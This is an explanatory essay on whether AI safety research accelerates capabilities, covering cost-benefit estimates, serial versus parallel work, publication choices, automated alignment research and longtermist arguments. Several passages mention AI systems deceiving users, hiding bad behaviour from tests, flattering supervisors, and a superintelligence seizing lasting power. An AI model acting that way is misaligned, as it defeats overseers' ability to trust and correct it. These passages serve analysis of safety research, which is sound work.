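Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to test each new method for both safety and general capability, so that they can improve what the paper calls the *safety-capabilities ratio*. For image models, the capability test could be ImageNet, which measures how well a model recognises objects in photographs. They advise the most cautious researchers to aim for almost no gain in capability.

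Their example is *anomaly detection*, in which a model flags anything very different from its training data. A self-driving car might flag a horse-drawn carriage and hand control to the driver. Researchers often score this by the chance that a model rates a random unusual image as stranger than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%. Image models with higher accuracy on ImageNet tend to score higher on this too. A researcher can therefore raise the safety score just by building a more accurate model, without making it any safer than ordinary progress would have. But some methods improve detection without making the model much more accurate. Safety researchers need such methods because, if the trend continued, even a model with perfect accuracy on ImageNet would score only about 88% on anomaly detection.

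Taken literally, a ratio favours projects with no side effects, however little they achieve. Christiano objected that one unit of safety progress with no gain in capability is worse than ten units of safety with one of capability. He would subtract the harm instead:

value of a project = safety progress − X × acceleration

Here X is the harm done by each unit of acceleration. In his example, the project with the side effect is better if X is less than 9. Hendrycks accepts that a side effect could be worth it if safety research became impossible without one. He thinks researchers are far from that point, since they can work on problems like anomaly detection and adversarial robustness without making models more capable.

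*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 LessWrong post, is stricter. It argues that anyone who thinks AI has more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe should demand overwhelming evidence before advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. It warns that people will easily find plausible excuses for capabilities work because it brings money and prestige. Any group can also go ahead without the others' agreement, so one that underestimates the danger can advance capabilities even if the rest hold back.

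One commenter, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, said these incentives did not match their experience. They felt more pressure in the other direction, because friends in the safety community admired safety work. They also thought many alignment researchers would feel uncomfortable contributing to something that could end humanity.

### Does a small speed-up grow over time?

The 2023 post also warns that small advances compound. In the discussion, its defender imagined a discovery that brings in an extra $2 billion in AI investment. If that sum grows by 20% a year, it becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years.

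The DeepMind commenter replied that compounding doesn't change how much time is lost. Suppose total investment is $100 billion and grows by 20% a year. An extra $2 billion puts the total where it would have been about 40 days later. After ten years, the total is $632 billion instead of $619 billion. The gap has grown to about $13 billion, but by then investment grows by that amount in about 40 days, so each level of investment still arrives about 40 days early.

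The same is true whenever the speed of progress depends only on how advanced the field already is, even if growth keeps accelerating. A discovery can have a larger effect if it also changes how fast the field grows, for instance by persuading investors to keep spending more each year. ChatGPT may have done that, but few safety papers attract that much attention.

The post also argues that safety researchers' contributions to capabilities may add up to something large, even if each researcher dismisses their own as tiny. Compounding doesn't affect this argument. To answer it, we need an estimate of all safety researchers' combined contribution.

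### Christiano's estimate

Christiano made one by multiplying three numbers:

cost of side effects ÷ benefit of safety research = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety. B is how much they speed up capabilities, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, compared with the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month.

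In one month, the whole field advances capabilities by a month. Safety researchers would contribute a share A of that month if they switched to capabilities, but while working on safety they contribute only A × B. Multiplying by C converts this acceleration into months of lost safety progress. The same researchers also advance safety by one month, so the ratio of safety progress lost to safety progress gained is A × B × C.

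Christiano put B at 10%, C at 10, and A at 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work. The harm is then 1% to 10% of the benefit. With A at 10%, a year of safety research brings capabilities forward by 0.12 months, or about four days. That does as much harm as losing 1.2 months of safety research, leaving a net gain of 10.8 months.

| A: safety researchers' share of the field | B: speed-up compared with direct capabilities work | C: harm of a month's acceleration | Cost as a share of benefit |
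|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 1,000% |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 100 | 100% |

If A is 10% and C is 10, the harm equals the benefit when B is 1. Christiano's impression was that many people in the safety community put B at about 1, and at about 10 for what they consider good alignment work. He thought the value of B was the most important disagreement. Side effects would be worth thinking about if B were 1, and a major consideration in choosing projects if it were 10.

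He also thought his figures were too pessimistic. By setting C at 10, he assumed that safety research is only a tenth of everything that makes AI safer, but he counted capabilities research as the only thing that brings powerful AI closer. Cheaper computing, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled staff also bring it closer, and Christiano attributed less than 30% of the total effect to research. That would reduce the range to between 0.3% and 3%, and his personal estimate was about 1%.

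Avoiding side effects also has a downside. Christiano guessed that abandoning 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as doing a bit less work on every topic, because the first researchers on a topic tend to achieve the most.

Even if the average side effect is small, some projects can have large ones. For example, a project might advance safety research by three days and capabilities by six hours. If C is 10, those six hours cancel out 2.5 days of safety progress, so the net gain is half a day. A project that advanced safety by one day with no side effect would be better. Christiano agrees that researchers should choose the topic with the smaller side effect if everything else is equal, but he doesn't expect this to matter in most choices.

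### How reliable are the three numbers?

A headcount may be misleading because it doesn't measure influence. One participant in a forum discussion argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had made a huge share of the past decade's progress in capabilities, and that safety researchers were closely involved with both. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rapidly scaling up GPT and founding a "safety-first" competitor each did more harm than any later safety work could repair. The writer admits that the analysis is not balanced and leaves out the details of the safety research.

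But training larger models such as GPT-3 and founding companies aren't side effects of safety research, which is all that Christiano was estimating.

Another reply is that safety researchers had more influence when few others took very powerful AI seriously. The participant who criticised the two companies thought this was still partly true, because most machine learning researchers dismissed ideas such as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI. That view is harder to defend now, because in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

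B is the hardest number to estimate because measuring a method's effect on one model doesn't show how much it speeds up the field. *Alignment and capabilities* gives a reason to expect a low average, since much of what advances AI, such as cheaper chips, the programming library PyTorch and the transformer, has nothing to do with alignment. One of Christiano's critics thought safety researchers had unusually valuable ideas, such as RLHF. Christiano answered that clever ideas usually matter less than spending more money on larger models.

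A value of 10 would mean that safety researchers speed up capabilities ten times as much by accident as they could on purpose. If that were true of safety research in general, any company that noticed could improve capabilities faster by moving its capabilities staff to safety. A value that high is more plausible for a few good ideas that the rest of the field has overlooked. B must also vary a lot between projects. A test that catches models lying may barely improve their capabilities, while a new training method could make them much more useful.

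C depends on what else people are doing to prepare for powerful AI. Christiano thought C used to be much lower than 10, because there was little useful preparation to interrupt, and he expected it to rise as the world responded. If C reached 100 and A were 10%, the harm would equal the benefit even with his low value of B, before his correction for the other causes of progress. Someone who thinks earlier AI would save many people now alive would choose a lower C, or a negative one.

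### Is safety research harder to speed up?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a different objection. In *A note about differential technological development*, he argues that safety research most lacks calendar time, which extra researchers can't replace.

Suppose that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year tasks, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four 25-year tasks that adding people can't speed up. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completed all 900 person-years but brought AI forward by two years would make success impossible, because the 25-year tasks could not be finished in time.

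Soares thinks that studying how existing models behave is mostly *parallel* work, which many people can do at once. Finding the right concepts for understanding minds is more *serial*, because each step depends on the last. He compares this search to Einstein's work on general relativity, and thinks a field may need a new generation of researchers to replace ideas that are subtly wrong. In his view, people who accept a little acceleration in exchange for more alignment progress usually lose time for serial work and gain parallel work, even though alignment isn't short of parallel work.

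Christiano disagreed and thought Soares had offered no real evidence. A commenter pointed out that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually hard to do in parallel. Engineering is easier to divide up, as the rapid advances made during wars suggest. Another participant replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle.

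The example also makes a short acceleration look more decisive than it usually is. If powerful AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 10 to 50 years from now, bringing it forward by a week has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of moving its arrival from after the 25-year mark to before it. That is a serious risk when the outcome is extinction, but a project could still be worth it if it raised the chance of success by more than that. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on additional parallel work adding almost nothing to the chance of success.

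Capabilities research has serial limits too. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that some steps in a training run or experiment have to wait for earlier ones. Even a million AI researchers would be useful only if they could share results and avoid duplicating each other's work. When serial steps limit capabilities progress, safety researchers who complete a few parallel capabilities tasks won't bring powerful AI much closer.

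Soares's argument requires alignment research to be more serial than capabilities research, and there is little evidence either way. Trammell writes that the relevant limit has barely been studied in AI research. He suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring how much more progress they make in a fixed time. Researchers could try the same experiment with alignment problems, but it would work best on well-defined ones, and Soares worries mainly about problems that nobody has defined yet.

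### Methods that pay for themselves

AI companies often present the overlap as an advantage. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it later set a goal of learning to optimise both together. But OpenAI also wanted safety progress to increase relative to capability progress, which is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for.

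Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that RLHF counts as safety research, even though it also made money, because later methods such as constitutional AI built on it. The company hopes useful alignment methods will encourage other developers to invest in safety. AI companies earn money from capable models, so their support for this argument is weak evidence for it, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives.

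*The case for a negative alignment tax* uses competition to make the same argument. Companies that hardly care about existential risk use RLHF because it improves their products. The ideal would be a method that removed the risk and improved models so much that nobody could compete without it. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post, compares this to solar power, whose cost fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. It recommends government support for neglected alignment research so that safe AI can become the cheaper choice too.

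An important difference from solar power is that an AI company may be able to keep the profitable part of a safety method and drop the rest, while a power company can't separate a solar panel's electricity from its cleanliness. One commenter doubted that RLHF would improve capability less if raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness. Competition gives companies a reason to use RLHF, but not necessarily to teach their models to refuse dangerous requests.

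Another commenter pointed out that alignment research could make today's models more useful on average, but the first very powerful AI could still be easier to build in a dangerous form than in a safe one. The post's defenders agreed. Government funding meant for safety could also go to capabilities research, because companies might describe it as safety research.

Training for capabilities can even make a model less safe. *Selective Generalization* (2025) reports a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment. In earlier work that it cites, models trained only on insecure code misbehaved in many unrelated situations. Adding examples of good behaviour to the training data was not enough to solve the problem. Some methods may still improve both capabilities and alignment, but developers have a reason to check each one.

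### Would companies do the work anyway?

If a method is profitable, companies have a reason to develop it without help from people worried about extinction. Hendrycks gives adversarial robustness as an example. If it became the best way to improve accuracy on ImageNet, many capabilities researchers would start working on it, and he thinks safety researchers should then leave it to them.

This is an argument from *neglectedness*, which means how little work a problem would receive if you did not work on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect a problem to be neglected if it mainly concerns rare disasters or the far future, or if solving it would help everyone a little without making anyone much money. They would rather safety researchers work on these problems than on what companies will pay for.

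Companies can be slow to find useful methods, though. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps. A small group around the game AI Dungeon knew about it a few years before it became widely known. If a safety method could go unnoticed for as long, developing it now might make models safer years earlier. Safety researchers might also develop it differently, for instance by testing how it fails before anyone puts it into a product.

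But the post uses the example as a warning. Once chain-of-thought prompting became public, companies trained their models to reason this way, and the models became more capable. As with RLHF, an early start brings forward both the safety benefit and the capability gain, so knowing that others would do the work eventually doesn't show which is larger.

Neglectedness is more useful for choosing between projects. Suppose two safety methods would be equally valuable, but companies will develop one within six months and nobody is likely to fund the other. A researcher can usually do more good by working on the unfunded one. Soares cautions that although unusual research is less likely to speed up AI, any speedup could be large, because nobody else might have had the same idea for years.

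### What should researchers publish?

These disagreements affect what researchers decide to publish. In 2023, Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field. It had a separate category, "alignment capabilities", for RLHF, constitutional AI and new methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless. It acknowledged that these methods often have economic value.

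This division depends more on the research's purpose than on its effects. DeepSeek's use of AI feedback shows that a published alignment method can also help a competitor train a better model. Measuring a method's effect on capabilities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, would help researchers identify such methods before publishing them.

Some researchers already run tests that could detect capability gains, but for a different reason. In experiments described on its Alignment Science blog in 2026, Anthropic tested how each safety method affected a model's knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions, to make sure the method didn't make the model worse. Researchers could use the same scores to see whether a method made the model better, and by how much, before deciding what to release.

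Soares wants researchers to be cautious about publishing anything that might bring powerful AI sooner, whether their work is mainstream or unusual. That caution makes sense if losing a little time could be decisive. If Christiano's estimate of about 1% is right, keeping most safety research secret would do more harm than good, because other developers couldn't use the methods and outsiders couldn't check them. OpenAI cites outside review as one reason it publishes safety research.

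Researchers can publish part of their work and withhold the rest. For example, they can describe how a model deceived its users and share the test that detected the deception, but leave out some details of a training method that also made the model better at planning.

### Should safety researchers build stronger models to study them?

Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and methods such as debate may not work on small models. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow, and may need large models to prove that such models are dangerous. OpenAI similarly said that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

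Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that existing models still offer many important and neglected problems, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build stronger models. They also reject the argument that a well-meaning company must stay ahead of careless competitors. They doubt that any company can count on keeping a large lead, and think the money spent on staying ahead might reduce risk more if it went to safety research.

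Christiano, who thinks ordinary side effects are usually small, is more sympathetic to this objection. A company that trains a larger model is trying to improve capabilities, so B is close to 1 instead of 0.1. Waiting may also do less harm than it seems. Easy discoveries make it attractive to be the first to study a new kind of model, but researchers can often make them later, when such models are available anyway. He considered the question complicated, but found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments unpersuasive.

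Soares imagines a conscientious researcher who wants to build AI that is almost dangerous, then pause and study it. The researcher expects many talented people to join the safety effort once they can see the danger. Soares doubts they would have much time to help, because other companies would soon make the same discoveries, thieves might steal the model, and excited developers would persuade themselves that it was safe to continue.

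A commenter on his post thought that building models close to the limit of what is possible might give people more time when it matters most, after they roughly understand how very powerful AI will work and before superintelligence arrives. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Another participant asked why such work wouldn't bring both dates forward, leaving the period no longer than before.

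One compromise is to stay slightly behind the leading models. Anthropic kept its first version of Claude for research and began releasing Claude only once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum copy of the company's statement, recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front without leading, but worried that Claude still seemed more advanced than anything the public could use.

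The compromise apparently didn't last. According to a critic's account summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The summary gives only the critic's side, but a company that relies on sales has an obvious reason not to stay behind its competitors.

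Critics also doubt that companies will stop when the danger becomes clear. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping oil while promising to deal with climate change later. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and wrote that the company would hold back further scaling "as needed". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. That same weekend, OpenAI publicly described how it was using AI to speed up its own research.

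## Can AI systems speed up safety research without speeding up capabilities research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a plan for an automated researcher that works on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. The company says this system could also do safety research. By the same reasoning, an automated safety researcher could probably do capabilities research.

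A person who invents a better test for lying mostly improves lie detection, but an AI system that can invent such tests has to write code, run experiments and interpret unclear results, and those skills are just as useful for making a model better at mathematics. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and safety and capabilities research both go through all four stages. An agent that learns to work out why training runs crash saves time for both the safety team and the team building the next flagship model. Improving the agent for the sake of safety is therefore close to direct capabilities work, which in Christiano's estimate would put B nearer to 1 than to 0.1.

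### Teaching AI the skills that safety research lacks

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, who both work on AI safety, think the order in which AI systems acquire skills could still favour safety. They argue that AI has to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual questions before people can hand safety research over to it. They want this to happen before AI becomes more dangerous in other ways, so they suggest speeding up the skills that alignment research needs most while speeding up AI in general as little as possible.

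One of these skills is *conceptual reasoning*, which is reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check against a known truth. Philosophy is the standard example. Alignment also has many of these questions, such as whether good behaviour in 10,000 tests is evidence of how a model would behave if it had real power.

A critic on LessWrong objected in 2026 that AI systems also lack the skills they need for capabilities research. The critic argues that they are poor at every kind of AI research partly because they weigh evidence badly and become unreliable when there is no right answer to check. The critic accepts that alignment probably needs more philosophy than capabilities research does, but doubts that anyone can improve philosophical reasoning without also improving other kinds of reasoning. Models trained on logic problems have improved on unrelated mathematics tests, and chain-of-thought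 prompting looked harmless before it led to reasoning models.

The critic also thinks trust is a bigger obstacle than skill. An AI that is brilliant at research but tells its supervisors what they want to hear is not much use for safety. Companies will probably produce the skill anyway as they build larger models, so the critic would rather people worked on alignment directly.

Supporters sometimes say that conceptual reasoning should be easy to improve because companies neglect it. When asked about side effects on capabilities, they may answer that companies have already found all the easy improvements. These claims conflict if conceptual reasoning is also useful for capabilities research.

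The objection shows that safety and capabilities research overlap, but a skill can help both and still help safety far more. The critic would reconsider if someone improved a narrow skill in a language model using a method that didn't also work for other skills. Researchers could look for such a case by improving a model's philosophical reasoning, then measuring how much it improved at alignment tasks and at ordinary machine learning.

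### How much research AI systems already do

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic rates its own research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached this level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

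The figures are based on about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic drew from its internal records, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Anthropic relied on its own product to judge how much that product contributed.

The 26% covers AI research as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether safety or capabilities research gained more. Anthropic's figures on computing power do separate the two. In one week of July, safety work got about 6% of the computing power used for AI research, but about 12% of that used for AI-driven research. Safety therefore wasn't neglected in AI-driven research compared with the rest of the company's research. But safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so neither percentage measures how much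 safety work the company did.

At OpenAI, agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked, though this measures running time rather than results. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Staff estimates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a poll of 130 research employees in which the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately.

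Even if staff work four times as fast, AI won't improve four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. METR later studied Anthropic's progress more closely and concluded, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. A similar estimate for safety would be harder to make, because safety benchmarks often rank models differently.

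### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most detailed test of automated safety research. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten alignment failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours or until their results stopped improving.

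The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the remaining safety gap it closed:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raises a score from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

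For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had one attempt and couldn't improve their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

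The headline result for deception also overstates the difference between the agents and the human researchers. The agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, but the first figure is for the agents' best methods and the second is an average over six people. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

The study rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but it had no rule against raising them. It therefore shows that AI agents can find safety methods that don't do much damage to those capabilities, but not that they can do so without advancing capabilities.

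The research system itself could advance capabilities more than any of the methods it finds. It searches for training methods that raise a score, so somebody could use much of the same system for capabilities research by replacing the deception benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic has published the code, but other AI companies could probably build something similar, so publication may have made little difference to them.

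In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the researchers measured this with the same kind of automated audit whose scores Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve, and they don't know whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

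In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. But The Decoder reports that the winning method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to its own production model.

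### Why safety may be harder to speed up

Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. A model that answers more mathematics questions correctly has probably become better at mathematics, but a model that behaves badly less often in tests may have become either safer or better at hiding bad behaviour.

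Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy* ones, where even experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. They argue that capabilities researchers can train a model, test it, change something and repeat, but alignment researchers want to know whether a model will do something terrible once people rely on it, and they can't safely find out by letting it try. They have to judge how much indirect evidence proves, which is a fuzzy task.

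People also make such judgements badly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval teaches a model to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss. Copies of the same model may also repeat the same mistake, so ten reports that agree could be little better evidence than one. A safety team that produces five times as many results is less than five times as productive if a third of them are wrong and it can't tell which.

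This argument applies less to failures that researchers already know how to test, which is why Chen and colleagues limit their claim to "well-characterized" ones. But they warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days. Each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

### A worked example

Suppose that AI does some research tasks ten times as fast as people do, and can do 80% of capabilities work but only 50% of safety work. People do the rest at their old speed. The overall speed-up follows a formula called *Amdahl's law*:

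speed-up = 1 / [(1 − share AI does) + share AI does / 10]

A capabilities project that used to take 100 days now takes 28 (20 days of human work and 8 of AI work), so it is about 3.6 times as fast. A safety project that also used to take 100 days now takes 55 (50 days of human work and 5 of AI work), so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

If a company had 90 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, it would now need about 20 safety researchers for safety to keep pace. Without hiring, it would have to move about eight people from capabilities to safety. This assumes that doubling the staff doubles the output, which is wrong for the serial work that worries Soares.

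Faster AI would widen the difference. If AI did its share instantly, capabilities research would be five times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, because only the human work would still take time. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The table shows the result for different invented shares. The last column gives the number of safety researchers the company would need for each one it had before, if it kept the same number of capabilities researchers.

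| Case | Capabilities work AI does | Safety work AI does | Capabilities speed-up | Safety speed-up | Safety staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 80% | 50% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Better conceptual reasoning | 85% | 70% | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Better safety measurements | 80% | 90% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| AI labour reserved for safety | 40% | 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

In the second row, both sides of the dispute about conceptual reasoning are partly right. Safety research falls behind by less than before, as Greenblatt and Stastny hope. But a year's worth of capabilities research takes 2.8 months instead of 3.4, so anyone whose work AI doesn't speed up, such as a government drafting a law, has about two weeks less.

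### What would let safety keep up

Better measurements, as in the third row, would turn fuzzy tasks into ones that AI can do and people can check, but only if they measure the right thing. With a bad test of deception, AI would produce misleading results faster.

Companies could also reserve AI labour for safety. In the fourth row, a company lets AI do only half of the capabilities work it could do, and safety research moves slightly ahead. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a similar policy for governments. Under it, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer if automated research crossed a danger threshold.

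Such a rule would have to specify where the resources go. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers used more computing power for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

Safety could also keep pace without such a rule if computing power limits capabilities research more than safety research. Redwood Research guessed that a fivefold speed-up in labour would double progress. If the same relationship holds for smaller speed-ups, the 3.6-fold speed-up in the starting example would make capabilities progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Safety research that needed little computing power could progress nearly 1.8 times as fast, which would be enough to keep up. This is plausible because, as Anthropic has observed, safety research usually needs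 less computing power, but that would no longer be true if the important failures appeared only in long, expensive experiments.

To find out which case is most realistic, companies would need to measure AI's effect on safety and capabilities research separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends asking safety teams and the teams that train new models how much AI helps them, and testing AI on tasks from both. Surveys would be the easiest way to start, though they are inaccurate. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would be more reliable but much more expensive. Most existing tests of AI research ability cover software engineering, which both kinds of team need.

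## Does the case for AI safety depend on caring about the far future?

Governments and donors have to decide how much to spend on safety research. Longtermists would spend a great deal, because an AI disaster could prevent a vast number of future lives. Others think the danger to people alive today is enough to justify spending far more than anyone does now. Both groups would fund much of the same research, but they disagree about when to stop spending and which disasters are worst.

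### The longtermist argument

The argument begins with the claim that future people count. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) assumes that a life of a given length and quality has the same value whenever it happens, and whether or not the person exists yet. He also assumes that two such lives are worth twice as much as one. Weaker assumptions can lead to the same conclusion. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom extends the argument to people who value friendship or noble character as well as happiness, and even to people who give future benefits somewhat less weight.

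There could also be very many future people. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) lives of 100 years each. This figure, from Bostrom's 2013 paper, leaves out space travel and conscious computers. If minds could run on computers throughout the reachable universe, his estimate rises to 10⁵² lives.

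In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) think the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. They also give a much lower figure of 10¹⁴, which is how many there will be if humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, with ten billion people born each century. The expected number is higher because small chances of a huge future raise the average. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, but a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years would make it about 100 times as large as the mammal figure.

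Even so, most of what people do now will make no predictable difference in a million years. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the world can enter *persistent states*, conditions that last extremely long once they begin. Extinction is the obvious example, and AI could create others. A superintelligence that took power could copy itself and would never age, so it might rule for as long as civilisation lasted. An authoritarian leader could also use superintelligence to crush all opposition and, before he died, hand power to an AI system that shared his goals.

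Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), put the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that he multiplied two estimates: a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that such AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. He made both estimates before ChatGPT was released. Someone who is now sure that human-level AI will arrive by 2120, but keeps Ord's second estimate, would put the risk at 20%.

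Finally, the argument requires that work done now can change the odds. Greaves and MacAskill assume a chance of at least 0.1% that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes, which would reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that saves a billion lives in expectation, or 100 lives for every $100. In 2020, saving one life with bednets against malaria cost around $4,000, so $100 saved about 0.025 lives.

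AI matters a lot to Greaves and MacAskill's case. If there are only 10¹⁴ future lives, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives and $100 spent on preventing pandemics saves 0.02, both fewer than the same money would save through bednets. Only AI safety still beats bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence about its cost-effectiveness. With 10²⁴ future lives, asteroid detection, pandemic prevention and AI safety all easily beat bednets.

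The case for longtermism may depend on AI risk as much as the case for AI safety depends on longtermism. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century. If the arguments for that risk are weak, spending on poverty, global health or climate change becomes relatively more attractive.

Bostrom used the same argument in 2003 to conclude that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. On his lowest estimate, each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses over ten trillion possible lives, which is a reason for faster progress. But he calculates that a small cut in existential risk outweighs even a very long delay. His rule of thumb, called *maxipok*, is therefore to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

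### Counting only people alive today

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that talking about the long term rarely adds anything in practice. AI alignment was a central example of a supposedly longtermist cause, but he cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, when many of his readers could expect to be alive. A 30-year-old who thinks AI might kill her before she is 60 has good reason to support safety research, whatever she thinks about people in the distant future. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise argues that existential risk is important even without "big philosophy ideas".

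Even if we are in danger, we still have to decide how much to spend on safety. Shulman and Thornley try to answer that with cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for major regulations. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war to get a 17% chance of a global catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

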